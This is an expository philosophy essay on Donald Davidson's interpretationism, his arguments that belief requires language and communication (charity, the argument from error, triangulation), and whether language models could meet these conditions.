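# Davidson's conditions for having thoughts, and whether language models meet them

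## What does it mean to say that thoughts are what an interpreter can attribute?

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher who wrote about action, language, mind and knowledge. He argued that beliefs, desires and intentions are states that another person could in principle work out from a creature's behaviour and surroundings. He also argued that only a creature that communicates in language with others about a shared world has any such states. According to Roskies in *Davidson on Believers*, he reached this second conclusion by way of the concept of belief. Animals and infants are the usual test cases, since they seem to think but do not speak. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the reverse case, since they produce fluent language but may have no thoughts.

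Suppose a chatbot says, "There is a cow in the field." The words get their meaning from English speakers and would mean the same thing printed on a card. Philosophers call this derived meaning. A farmer who sincerely says the same sentence also expresses a belief. What would have to be true for the chatbot's sentence to express one too?

Belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a claim that can be true or false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, to believe that there is eggplant for dinner is to hold that claim true, and to desire eggplant for dinner is to want the same claim to be true. Lepore and Ludwig note that a report of someone's belief can be true even when the belief is false. They also note that replacing "the earth" in such a report with "the third planet from the sun" can make a true report false, though both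 phrases refer to the same planet. Anyone who attributes a belief therefore has to get right both which thing the subject is thinking of and how the subject thinks of it.

### The ideal interpreter

Philosophers disagree about what makes a mental state concern one thing and not another. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* distinguishes three main approaches: one begins with conscious experience, one with causal and informational links between the state and the world, and one with the person who interprets the subject. Davidson's view belongs to the last of these, interpretationism. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, states its general thesis as a biconditional, a claim that two things always hold or fail together. In slightly simpler words than his:

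> x believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter, suitably informed about x, would attribute to x the belief that p.

The interpretationist holds that this thesis is true a priori, meaning that reflection on the concept of belief is enough to establish it. The ideal interpreter is an idealised human being. She may know a great deal about what x does and where x is, but she must not start out knowing what x believes, or the thesis becomes trivial.

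Interpretationism holds that an ideal interpreter who does everything right cannot be wrong about what someone believes. This is stronger than the claim, which hardly anyone would dispute, that people find out what others believe by interpreting what they say and do. A doctor finds out about an infection by reading a thermometer, but a patient can have an infection and a normal temperature, so even a perfect reading can mislead the doctor. If interpretation were evidence for belief in the same way, an ideal interpreter could do everything right and still be wrong. Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is "all there is to learn". It follows that no hidden fact beyond the reach of such an interpreter could settle whether the chatbot believes that there is a cow in the field.

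The thesis requires more for belief than a disposition to produce certain words. Byrne contrasts it with a theory on which believing that snow is white just is being disposed to produce the words "snow is white". The interpreter has no role in that theory, and a chatbot with the right habits of output would count as having the belief. On the interpreter thesis, a user who feels that the chatbot believes what it prints may be mistaken, because the ideal interpreter's verdict is the one that counts.

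Byrne denies that the biconditional states what belief consists in. Neither side is more basic than the other, and the concept of belief appears on both sides, because the interpreter's attributions are themselves beliefs. Some philosophers take interpretationism to include the stronger claim that attribution constitutes belief. The biconditional alone is enough for asking whether a given system has beliefs, though it does not explain how to build a believer out of non-mental parts.

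Another question is which facts the interpreter may use. Byrne discusses the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's case of a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars that uses a vast list of rules for what a typical human would do in each circumstance. Peacocke thinks this body has no attitudes, however convincing its behaviour. Byrne finds the verdict debatable, and adds that an interpretationist who accepts it can let the interpreter know about inner facts of this kind. Davidson thought the interpreter need not look inside the subject's head, so on his version a machine's unfamiliar internal workings do not by themselves disqualify it from having thoughts.

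### Interpreting Karla

Versions of interpretationism differ over how the ideal interpreter proceeds. Daniel Dennett's interpreter follows the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. Davidson's interpreter practises radical interpretation, working out from scratch what a speaker means and believes. Davidson adapted the idea from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who had imagined a linguist compiling a translation manual for an unknown language.

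Piers Rawling, who wrote his dissertation under Davidson, illustrates the interpreter's situation with castaways. A shipwreck strands the interpreter on an island with Karla, who speaks German, a language he has never heard. He has no dictionary and knows nothing about her opinions, but he can watch her, listen to her and see what she sees.

After a while he notices that Karla accepts the sentence "Es regnet" on some occasions and rejects it on others. Davidson assumes he can tell that she holds the sentence true, and Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, explains that this attitude is useful because an observer can detect it without knowing either what the sentence means or what belief lies behind it. Byrne objects that to hold a sentence true is already to believe something, so the interpreter's starting evidence contains a mental fact. Byrne thinks Davidson's own reasons for insisting on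 public evidence should have led him to begin with mere sounds and movements. Ludwig's account weakens this objection, since Davidson introduces holding true only as an intermediate stage and assumes that the interpreter can identify it from plainer behaviour. That assumption seems safe for a human castaway, because nobody doubts that Karla accepts some sentences and rejects others, but whether a chatbot ever holds a sentence true is part of what is in dispute.

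The interpreter now compares Karla's acceptances with the weather. He goes from a single observation to a regularity, and from the regularity to an interpretation:

> On Tuesday at noon Karla holds "Es regnet" true, and it is raining near her.
>
> At any time, Karla holds "Es regnet" true if and only if it is raining near her.
>
> "Es regnet", as Karla uses it at any time, is true if and only if it is raining near her then.

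Inferring the regularity from Tuesday's observation is ordinary induction, with the usual risks. Inferring the interpretation from the regularity is harder, because the regularity concerns what Karla accepts, while the interpretation concerns what would make her sentence true, and people sometimes accept false sentences.

But whether Karla accepts a sentence depends on both what it means in her language and what she believes. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). If "Es regnet" means that it is raining, then Karla believes that it is raining, and she is right. If it means that the sun is shining, then she believes in every downpour that the sun is shining, and she is wrong every time. Both pairings of meaning and belief fit the interpreter's notes exactly. He could work out either one if he knew the other,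 but he knows neither. He needs what Davidson called "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied" (quoted in Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*).

Davidson's method is the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must find a speaker largely rational and largely right about her surroundings. The interpreter assumes what the speaker believes and uses that to work out what her words mean. Davidson later divided the principle into correspondence and coherence. Correspondence is the assumption that in the simplest cases Karla's beliefs are about the things around her that cause them, and are mostly true. If she is standing in the rain, the interpreter takes her to believe that it is raining, and rules out the reading on which "Es regnet" means that the sun is shining. Coherence is the assumption that her beliefs fit together logically.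 If she never accepts "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht" together, and accepts one whenever she rejects the other, the interpreter has reason to treat "nicht" as her word for "not".

He then divides her sentences into words, pairs "Schnee" with snow and "ist weiss" with white things, and derives truth conditions for sentences that she has not yet spoken. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how, in formal languages, finitely many such pairings yield a truth condition for each of infinitely many sentences, and Davidson applied the same method to natural languages. The interpreter can also use the derived sentences to test his pairings. Since snow is white and grass is green, he would not go wrong about "Schnee ist weiss" alone if he took it to be true if and only if grass is green. But if he had paired "Schnee" with grass, he would go wrong when Karla pointed to a snowdrift and said "Das ist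 Schnee".

Rawling calls "charity" a purposeful misnomer, since the principle has nothing to do with generosity and anyone who drops it is no longer interpreting. On Ludwig's reading, Davidson went further and took the requirements of interpretation to be part of what it is to be a speaker, so that nobody who has a language could be massively wrong about the world around her. A critic could reply that an interpreter may have to assume a stranger is mostly right in order to get started, while the stranger is in fact mostly wrong, cannot be interpreted, and still thinks. Interpretationism rules this out by denying that there are facts about belief beyond what an ideal interpreter would conclude. Without that claim, charity is advice about method. Curry (2020) makes a different objection in *Interpretivism and norms*, arguing that people attribute beliefs by a wide variety of standards, so an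 interpretationist must either give up the idea that norms fix belief or accept a mixture of norms that shifts with context.

### When charity requires a mistake

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the interpreter aims to make the speaker intelligible, and that attributing a false belief sometimes does this better than attributing a true one. Charity therefore does not require the interpreter to attribute only true beliefs.

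One clear afternoon the interpreter is on the roof of Karla's hut, rinsing it with buckets of water, and the water streams past her doorway. She says "Es regnet" and runs to cover the firewood on the far side of the clearing. Halfway there she looks back, sees him, says "Es regnet nicht" and leaves the wood uncovered. Water is still pouring off the roof.

He could avoid attributing any error to her by revising the meaning. If "Es regnet" means that water is falling near the speaker's home, what she said in the doorway was true. But then it makes no sense that she ran to the distant woodpile, or that she took the sentence back while the water was still falling. If the sentence means that it is raining, she falsely believed for half a minute that it was raining, and everything she did was reasonable. By attributing this one false belief, which anyone in that doorway might have formed, he gives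 up correspondence in a single case but makes the whole episode coherent.

The evidence does not always settle which thoughts an interpreter should attribute. Davidson considered someone who regularly applies "blue" to things that most people call green, such as emeralds. An interpreter can take her to mean green by "blue" and to have true beliefs about emeralds, or to mean blue and to have false ones. Davidson held that nothing in the world settles the choice, provided that the interpreter sticks to it, and he compared the two interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Rawling thinks that the comparison fails. When someone changes from feet to metres, the objects measured stay the same, but when an interpreter changes interpretations, the beliefs change and only the subject's dispositions to behave stay the same. If there is nothing more to beliefs than interpretation can yield,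 and equally good interpretations yield different ones, it seems to him to follow that there are no beliefs. Byrne suggests that in such cases an ideal interpreter would say it is indeterminate whether the subject believes that p. That works well for a few colour words, but the objection has more force the more widely the rival interpretations differ. Rawling allows that beliefs could be real on Davidson's terms if there were far less indeterminacy than Davidson sometimes claimed.

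### Holism and externalism

In Karla's doorway, the interpreter could identify her belief about the rain only together with her beliefs about firewood and her wish to keep it dry. Holism is the general claim that a state counts as a particular belief only through its place among many other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes that there is a cow in the field also believes, more or less, that cows are animals, that a field is a place and that a cow can leave it, and she will act accordingly if she wants milk or fears cattle. Without enough of these other states, it becomes unclear that the remaining one concerns a cow. The philosopher Michael Dummett objected that holism makes it hard to see how anyone learns a language, since people learn languages piece by piece and holism seems to require mastering the whole at once. If holism is right, one apt sentence about a cow is very weak evidence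 that a chatbot has a belief about cows. An interpreter needs a large and mostly consistent body of sentences held true, along with conduct that fits them.

Correspondence leads to externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's relations to things outside her. If an interpreter has to work out what Karla's simplest beliefs are about from what causes them, then different causes make for different beliefs. Suppose a duplicate of Karla, identical to her in every internal physical respect, has lived among animals that look just like cows but belong to another species. When Karla thinks about a cow, her duplicate thinks about one of those animals, although nothing inside their heads differs. Davidson took the relevant causes to be ordinary objects and events, whereas Quine had taken them to be stimulations of the senses. But any belief has a long chain of causes,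 and something has to determine which of them the belief is about. Davidson's answer was triangulation, in which two creatures react to the same object and to each other's reactions.

### What a language model is

A language model is a large neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word or word-fragment is. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing. An algorithm has it repeatedly predict the next fragment and, after each attempt, adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. If the training data are only text, the network's only contact with cows during this stage is through sentences people wrote about them. The developers then train it further on human feedback. People compare or rate its answers, and the algorithm makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely.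 Many developers also reward answers that a program can verify as correct, such as working code.

A deployed model receives a person's message and produces its reply a fragment at a time, adding each fragment to the input for the next. In most products the network's parameters stay fixed throughout the conversation, so what the person tells the model changes only the text it is working from. Many deployed models also accept images and can use tools, for instance to search the web or run code.

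According to The Decoder, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers keep logs of an AI system's propositional attitudes, and he places this proposal in the tradition of radical interpretation, Davidson's method. He concedes that a complete log is impossible because a system could have infinitely many attitudes, but he thinks researchers could log the currently active ones or the most important ones.

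An interpreter who tried this with the cow in the field would find that a model can produce the sentence in very different ways. If the user asked for the opening line of a story, no interpreter would conclude that the model holds the sentence true. If the user uploaded a photograph, a real cow would be among the causes of the reply, by way of the camera and the image file. If the user asked what was in the field behind her house without supplying a picture, the model would have only her question and its training to go on, and any cow there would play no part in the answer.

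## Why did Davidson think that belief requires language?

Speech clearly depends on thought. Davidson opened *Thought and talk* (1975) with the example of a speaker who says "The candle is out". To say this in English, she must intend her words to be true if and only if a particular candle is out, and believe that the sounds she makes will have that meaning. It is much less clear whether thought depends on speech. People sometimes have an idea and cannot find the words for it, and a dog barking at the foot of a tree seems to think something without any words.

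In an essay that appeared in Portuguese as *Pensamento e Fala* (2013), Davidson held that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it can interpret the speech of another. But he did not think that thinking is silent talking, he allowed for thoughts that the thinker has no words for, and he denied that language explains thought or that thought explains language. Two people need not share a language, so long as each can understand what the other says. Because the condition is understanding others' speech, a chatbot does not meet it just by producing sentences.

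He set the argument out in steps in "Rational Animals" (1982). By a rational animal Davidson meant one that has propositional attitudes, however confused or badly supported they are. A normal adult is rational in this sense, and a snail or a week-old infant is not. The argument has three premises:

> Every propositional attitude requires a background of beliefs.
>
> Having a belief requires having the concept of belief.
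>
> Having the concept of belief requires having a language.

If all these premises are true, a creature without a language has no beliefs, and so no desires, fears or intentions. Davidson thought he had shown that thought requires a background of beliefs. He was less sure of the other premises, and warned that readers could challenge his reasoning at several points.

### The dog and the oak

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher, described a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. People watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right.

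Davidson asked which belief the dog is supposed to have. The oak is the oldest tree in sight, and it may also be the tree that the cat climbed last time. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, and we could find this out by asking a few questions. It is hard even to make sense of asking whether the dog believes one but not the other. Davidson had made the same point in 1975 about a dog that knows its master is home. If the master is Mr Smith and also the president of the bank, it is just as hard to make sense of asking whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home.

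One way to avoid this problem is to report the belief without saying how the dog thinks of the tree, as in "The dog believes, of that oak, that the cat went up it." Davidson replied that such a report still implies that the dog picks out the tree in some way, and he could not see what way would suit a dog. If the dog thinks of the oak as a tree, then by holism it should also have other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water, have leaves or needles and can burn, though Davidson had no fixed list in mind.

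Choices are not much better evidence of what someone thinks than barking is. In 1975 Davidson imagined a man who takes an apple when someone offers him an apple and a pear. The man may prefer apples, red things, whatever is on his left, or whatever he saw first. An experimenter can swap the positions of the fruit and try again, but she still has to find out which options he regards as the same, and the usual ways of testing preferences all rely on words to do this.

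Davidson did not think any of this proved his thesis. He remarked that dog lovers would find it less persuasive than other people would, and in 1982 he concluded only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". He also had to deal with the fact, stressed by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, that people successfully explain and predict what dogs and frogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and have no practical alternative.

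Davidson used the example of a heat-seeking missile to show that we can have good reason to explain something's behaviour by beliefs and desires it doesn't have. An onlooker who knows nothing about missiles may have no better explanation of its flight than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane and believes it can do so by turning. Davidson wrote that he knew better because he knew that people with that desire and those beliefs had designed and built the missile. A chatbot's sentence about a cow might be explained in a similar way, by the beliefs about cows held by the people whose writing the model learned from.

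Davidson admitted that many animals behave far more like people than missiles do, and that often nobody has a better explanation of their behavior than one that attributes beliefs to them. So the missile example shows that attributing beliefs can be useful where there are none, but it does not show that dogs lack beliefs. To show that they do, he had to find something that thought requires and that only language can supply.

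### The coin in the pocket

Davidson based his argument on the concept of belief, which he explained using surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. His belief has changed, but to be surprised, and not just startled, he must also notice the contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, and so come to believe that his earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief.

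This shows at most that surprise requires the concept of belief. To extend the argument to all belief, Davidson claimed that having any belief requires having many others, and that nobody could have so many without being open to surprises of this kind. He meant only that thinkers must be able to have some thought about some belief, not that they always attend to their own thoughts.

Davidson found some support in the philosopher Donald Weiss, who imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet. Arthur hatches on earth, never meets another creature and has no language, and people observe him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of shiny metal, tries to hammer it out and fails. He tries again more slowly and fails again. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, piles a lot of wood on the fire and succeeds. Weiss concluded that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs.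 Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised then he had reflective thoughts, but objected that Weiss had already assumed this in the words he used to describe Arthur's movements.

The claim that every believer can be surprised seems to me the weak point, or at any rate the point with least behind it.

Malcolm thought that a dog can believe that the cat went up the oak, and that it would need language only to be aware of its own belief. Davidson's story about the coin fits Malcolm's view rather well, because the belief changes before anyone reflects on the change. A dog that digs for a bone, finds nothing and starts digging elsewhere may also have changed its belief without reflecting on the change. "Rational Animals" asserts that a creature that can lose a belief must also be able to notice the loss, but doesn't explain why.

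In 1975 Davidson had argued more directly that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. This argument meets the same difficulty, since a belief can be mistaken whether or not the believer understands that it can. Davidson's claim seems to rest on the idea that the mistake has to be a mistake for the creature itself. A stopped clock is wrong only for people who read it as telling the time. Marcia Cavell, Davidson's wife, who wrote the introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), describes the concept he required as that of "making a mistake by the creature's own lights". So anyone who attributes a false belief to the dog has to explain what makes it false by the dog's lights and not only by ours. That demand is fair, but Davidson did not show that only a creature with the concept of belief could satisfy it. According to Couto (2022), he later dropped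 surprise and spoke only of the concept of belief. This avoids some objections but still does not show that having beliefs requires having that concept.

### The argument from error

If a believer needs the concept of belief, Davidson still has to explain why that concept requires language. Having the concept means understanding that the way things are can differ from the way someone takes them to be, which amounts to having the concept of objectivity. A creature can tell colours and shapes apart, learn from experience and react to new things as it reacted to similar old ones without showing that it understands this difference. Two people who argue about whether a coin is in a drawer do show that they understand it, because they must have the same coin and drawer in mind and each must think the other is wrong about them.

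People also regularly use the concept of belief to understand one another. Karla's interpreter needed it to make sense of her mistake about the rain. Davidson claimed in 1975 that people have the idea of belief only because of its role in cases like this, where it accounts for the difference between the sentences a speaker holds true and those that are true.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs the reasoning as an "argument from error". In slightly simpler words:

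Davidson argued that a creature must have the concept of error to have the concept of belief. He held that it has the concept of error only if there is scope for applying that concept correctly in its experience and behaviour, and that there is such scope only if the creature communicates, or has communicated, with another in a shared language. He concluded that only a creature that communicates, or has communicated, has the concept of belief.

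The demand for scope is a version of an idea that Ludwig traces at least to Immanuel Kant. The idea is that someone who has a concept must have some use for it, in circumstances that give her grounds for applying it. If nothing in a creature's life could ever count as an error, it is hard to see what it would mean for the creature to have the concept of error.

Davidson was confident that communication gives a creature the concept of an objective truth. His argument also needed the claim that nothing else does, and of that claim he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He added that he had no idea how else anyone could arrive at the concept, and he offered an analogy with surveyors' triangulation in place of a proof.

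A surveyor who wants to know how far away a tree is marks out a baseline of known length and measures the angle to the tree from each end. If the baseline has length *b* and the angles are *α* and *β*, the tree's distance from the baseline is

*b* sin *α* sin *β* / sin(*α* + *β*).

If you sight a tree from both ends of a 10-metre baseline and the angle at each end is 80 degrees, the tree is about 28 metres away. Someone bolted to the earth could see the tree's direction but could not get to the other end of a baseline. Davidson claimed that this person would not know the distance and could not even give content to the question of how far away the tree is. In the same way, he thought, a creature that never communicates could not give content to the question of whether the world is as the creature takes it to be. A second creature supplies the other point of view, and language is the baseline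 between them.

The image explains what Davidson had in mind, but it does little to support the claim he could not prove. A surveyor can work alone, taking one angle and then walking to the other end of the baseline to take the second. The bolted man lacks the freedom to move, and the nearest equivalent of that freedom for a thinker would be the ability to consider the same thing at different times. Davidson still relied on the claim in later essays. Ludwig quotes one from 1991, in which Davidson wrote of the concept of objectivity that "only communication can provide the concept".

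### How much use must a concept have?

The phrase "scope for applying" a concept can mean several things, and Ludwig distinguishes four. The creature may have to apply the concept actually, or only have the disposition to apply it in suitable circumstances. And its applications may have to be objectively correct, or they may only have to be appropriate from the creature's own subjective point of view. If the rest of the argument is sound, these readings make different demands on a creature that has beliefs:

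| | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual** | It has really communicated with another | It has had experiences as if of communicating |
| **Dispositional** | It could communicate with another, given the chance | It would respond as a communicator does, given suitable experiences |

Davidson assumed the actual, objective reading, but Ludwig doubts that the argument entitles him to it. We find out which concepts someone has by looking at what she can do with them, not at her history, and Davidson's own radical interpreter tries to work out a speaker's dispositions. On correctness, Ludwig considers a brain in a vat whose states and experiences are just like an ordinary person's. It is not obvious that such a brain is worse placed than we are to have the concept of an object. The philosopher Barry Stroud had argued that excluding such cases requires a verification principle, roughly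 that a concept has content only if its user can really check whether it applies.

Even on the dispositional, subjective reading, a creature would still need a language to have beliefs, though it might never have talked to anyone. If actual communication is necessary, a newly trained language model cannot have beliefs before its first exchange with a person, unless its training already counts as communication. If the disposition is enough, the model could have beliefs before that exchange, provided that it would understand someone who addressed it.

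### The man who was a tree

Ludwig's more serious objection is that a creature could have a use for the concept of error without communicating at all. Suppose someone sees what she takes to be a man standing on a hillside. She walks towards him for a couple of minutes, looks again and sees a small withered tree. Her earlier and present beliefs concern different times, so they do not directly contradict each other. But she also believes that two things cannot occupy the same place at once, that withered trees do not take root in minutes and that men do not turn into trees. She cannot consistently keep all these beliefs, and the sensible conclusion is that she was wrong about the man. Like Karla's interpreter, she makes better sense of things by attributing a false belief, in this case to herself.

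Ludwig says only that if she has the concept of belief, this is an occasion for using it. The example does not show that she has the concept, but his claim is enough to damage the argument from error, which depends on there being no such occasions outside communication.

Davidson could reply that an adult who knows about hillsides and withered trees has been talking to people all her life. The objection needs a creature with no such history, so Arthur is a better example than the walker. Would anything in Arthur's solitary life make his first attempt with the metal wrong, and not just different from his last? Davidson wrote in 1997 that without a second person there is "no basis for a judgment that a reaction is wrong". Ludwig's walker does seem to have a basis, because her mistake conflicts with her other beliefs. If Davidson answers that a creature alone from birth would have no beliefs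 about men, trees or metal for anything to conflict with, he is relying on a separate argument about how a thought comes to be about one thing rather than another. In that case, the argument from error cannot show by itself that belief requires language.

Ludwig also suggests that a creature could recognise another's point of view without sharing a language with it, for example by seeing it search in the wrong place and taking it to be mistaken. Davidson denied that observing another creature is enough to supply the concept of objectivity. He thought that each must be aware of sharing thoughts and a world with the other, and that only communication brings this awareness. But people who watch Malcolm's dog from the window do appear to recognise a mistaken thinker with whom they share no language. Davidson cannot dismiss this appearance by saying that languageless creatures have no thoughts,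 because that is what his argument is meant to prove.

Davidson's doubts about whether the dog thinks of the tree as an oak or as the oldest tree in sight remain. Ludwig thinks they show only that human concepts are too fine-grained to describe the dog's thoughts exactly. He supports this reply with Davidson's own comparison between interpretations and temperature scales. If rival interpretations of one speaker can be equally good, several rough English descriptions of what the dog thinks might all be acceptable. Rawling's objection to the comparison also applies to Ludwig's use of it, but Davidson himself could hardly raise that objection.

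### Could anyone confirm that a dog thinks?

Couto reads Davidson as a sceptic about animal minds. On this reading, Davidson never meant to deny that creatures without language think, and his arguments show only that nobody could ever confirm that they do. Couto's example is a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner comes home. Saying that Fido believes his owner is home explains the wagging, but so would countless other sets of beliefs, and nothing Fido does could settle which of them he has. Couto calls the attribution pragmatically justified, meaning that it helps explain and predict what Fido does, but its usefulness is no evidence that Fido literally has the belief.

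Davidson denied that creatures without language have thoughts, though he was cautious about his argument for this. He put the word "argument" in quotation marks and admitted that he could not complete it. In "Rational Animals" he wrote that where a creature's behaviour lacks a sufficiently complex pattern "there is no thought", and that he believed only creatures with language have such a pattern. He also wanted to show how we could go on explaining the behaviour of speechless creatures by attributing beliefs to them while recognising that they "do not actually have propositional attitudes".

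Couto also cites a 1975 remark in which Davidson said that we need not accept the proposal he had just outlined. But in the essay, the proposal was that to believe that snow is white is to be disposed to utter some sentence with that meaning. Davidson rejected this because a creature without language might be in the same mental state as someone who could sincerely say that snow is white. He then went on to his main argument, which depends on error.

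Scepticism of this kind is also hard to reconcile with interpretationism. If even an ideal interpreter would never attribute the belief to Fido, interpretationism implies that Fido does not have it, and there is no further fact to be sceptical about. Couto's reading fairly describes how much Davidson's arguments establish, but the essays make it hard to accept as an account of what he thought.

### Animals and infants

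Philosophers who credit animals with thoughts disagree about how closely those thoughts resemble ours. Couto contrasts Peacocke, who allows that they may differ from an adult human's only in degree, with Anthony Kenny and David DeGrazia, who think they differ in kind. Both sides can accept holism. The dog's belief about the tree may belong to a network of beliefs about chasing, climbing and hiding, with no connection to soil or leaves. "Tree" would then be our nearest word for something the dog thinks of differently.

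Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can have reasons for acting that it can use only in one context, such as its social life. She accepts that such reasons are the animal's own only if they cohere with others and leave room for mistakes. But she denies that this takes a general ability to combine any thought with any other in reasoning. If she is right, Davidson's demands for a background and for the possibility of error are reasonable, and some animals meet them without language.

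Some philosophers see a simple awareness of error in vervet monkeys, which give alarm calls when predators approach. Young monkeys often give the wrong call. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth studied these calls, and on one interpretation of the evidence, adults correct the young, though other researchers dispute this. Davidson thought that correction by itself only alters dispositions, and he compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. Couto adds that nobody can tell from the outside whether the older monkeys are spotting mistakes or merely adapting their behaviour.

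This answer may prove too much, because if corrective behaviour is never evidence of a grasp of error, it is not clear why verbal behaviour should be better evidence. A chatbot that writes "I was wrong" after a user corrects it may only be producing the kind of reply that its training made likely, and the same doubt applies to tests of whether models can keep track of other people's false beliefs. Davidson treated speech differently because he thought that understanding a speaker requires the concept of error. But this applies only to a creature that really understands, and an observer of monkeys or chatbots is still trying to find out whether they do.

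Infants are a harder case for Davidson than dogs because they grow into thinkers. In a passage Couto quotes, Davidson describes a teacher who rewards a child for making the right sounds in situations the teacher groups together. At this stage, all the relations between the child, the teacher and the things around them are causal. The child's responses become words and thoughts when they are "complex enough to deserve the term". Davidson allowed for borderline cases but thought the difference between having some attitudes and having none was dramatic.

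Defenders of infant belief will argue that children have beliefs before they start learning language. Babies too young to talk tend to look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a toy vanishing from behind a screen, and many developmental psychologists infer that the babies expected something else. Davidson could accept the observation but reject the inference by saying that the babies are startled, not surprised. He would then have to explain why the same child, staring in the same way at the same empty space a couple of years later, is surprised.

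## How is triangulation supposed to fix what a thought is about?

When we call a staring child surprised, and not just startled, we assume that she had a thought about the toy that has vanished. The argument from error does not explain why that thought is about the toy rather than the screen or the light reaching her eyes. Davidson tried to explain this in "Epistemology Externalized" and "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (both 1991) and in "The Second Person" (1992). He again concluded that a creature that has never interacted with another has no thoughts, but this time he argued from the causes of thoughts.

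### Too many causes

Davidson began with externalism. He held that the thought "There's a cow" is about cows, even when no cow is present, because seeing cows has typically caused thoughts like it. But other things have typically caused them too. Each time a girl looks at a cow and says "cow", light from the animal has entered her eyes and set off nerve cells there. Each cow also had a mother, and the causes go back to events that happened before cows existed and without which there would be none now. Ludwig describes the problem as finding where in this chain of causes the object of her thought lies.

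Taking a thought to be about its most dependable cause gives the wrong result. The blog post *Triangulation* (2021) works through Davidson's "The Second Person", in which a child learns to say "table" when a table is present. A table prompts the word only in good conditions, such as enough light, but the right pattern of stimulation at the child's eyes prompts it every time. If the word were about its most dependable cause, the child would be talking about that stimulation.

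Davidson saw a similar difficulty with responses. The girl shouts "cow" on Monday and whispers it with her mouth full on Tuesday. An observer counts these as the same response because he hears the same word twice, but he could instead group the whisper with everything else she has whispered. Nothing in her movements favours his grouping. Davidson thought that for a solitary creature "there can be no answer to the question" of what it is responding to, and he stressed that he was not asking how an observer could find out.

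Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that a solitary speaker's behaviour does not settle whether his words are about objects or about the stimulations those objects cause. The example is a Robinson Crusoe who has spent his entire life alone but makes the same sounds as an English speaker. Robinson says "banana" when he sees, smells or touches one, and a banana does not seem to him to get bigger as it comes closer, even though its image in his eye grows. The word may seem obviously to be about bananas, since they appear to be the only cause common to all these cases. But all the stimulations of eye, nose or hand that would prompt Robinson to accept "This is a banana" can be gathered into one class, and a member of that class causes him to say the word every time he says it. The class is untidy, but nothing in Robinson's behaviour rules it out as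 what the word is about.

### The child, the teacher and the table

Davidson's solution was to add a second creature. In his example, a child babbles, and when she makes a sound like "table" near a table, her teacher rewards her. Before long she says "table" whenever she is near one, so she now reacts to tables in similar ways. The teacher does too, since he sees them as things of one kind. He also hears her attempts at the word as similar.

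We can imagine one line running from the child towards the causes of her saying "table", and another from the teacher towards the causes of his own reaction. Each person's nerve firings lie only on their own line, but the two lines meet at the table. Davidson took this common cause to be what the child is responding to, so on his account her word is about the table and not about events in her eyes.

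So far only a bystander needs to know about the triangle. Davidson also required the two creatures to react to each other's reactions, because only then could they use the triangle themselves. The child has in effect noticed that the teacher does similar, rewarding things when she makes similar sounds, and the teacher is trying to get similar sounds from her when he sees similar things. This works only if they sort things alike from the start. If the child naturally grouped tables with dogs because both have four legs, the rewards would seem to her to come at random. Davidson concluded that for anyone to be a speaker "there must be others enough like oneself".

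This triangle is an actual arrangement of causes that animals can take part in, whereas the surveyor's triangle in "Rational Animals" was only an analogy. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, repeats Davidson's example of two lionesses who hunt a gazelle by watching it and each other and adjusting to what they see. Davidson often called this primitive triangulation. He thought it was enough to show that the lionesses are reacting to the gazelle rather than to the stimulation of their own eyes.

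Davidson did not think triangulation was enough for thought. In 1991 he wrote that the presence of creatures interacting with each other and a common environment is "at best a necessary condition" for the concept of objectivity. He later explained that a creature may be able to tell cats from other things and still lack the concept of a cat, because to have the concept it must understand what it would be to mistake something else for a cat. As in the argument from error, he held that only communication provides this understanding.

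### The argument in steps

Ludwig's 2011 reconstruction has eleven steps. Shortened, and in slightly simpler words, it runs as follows:

1. Facts about what a creature thinks and means rest on the basic facts, which concern its causal dealings with its surroundings and which we can state without using any mental or semantic word.
2. If a creature has thoughts about its surroundings, the basic facts must therefore settle what those thoughts are about.
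3. They settle this only if they single out one common cause of the creature's similar responses as a better candidate than the others.
4. For a creature on its own, they always leave many equally good candidates.
5. For two creatures that react to each other and to their surroundings, they can single out a common cause of a response that both make.
6. So only a creature that has interacted with another in this way can have thoughts about its surroundings.
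7. Such interaction yields thoughts only if it is complex enough for us to interpret it as communication.
8. A creature that cannot think about its surroundings cannot think at all.

The conclusion is that only a creature that communicates, or has communicated, with another can think.

In this argument, thoughts rest on the basic facts only in the sense that two creatures could not differ in what they think without also differing somewhere in the basic facts. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. Davidson accepted it but always denied that anyone could define "belief" in causal terms.

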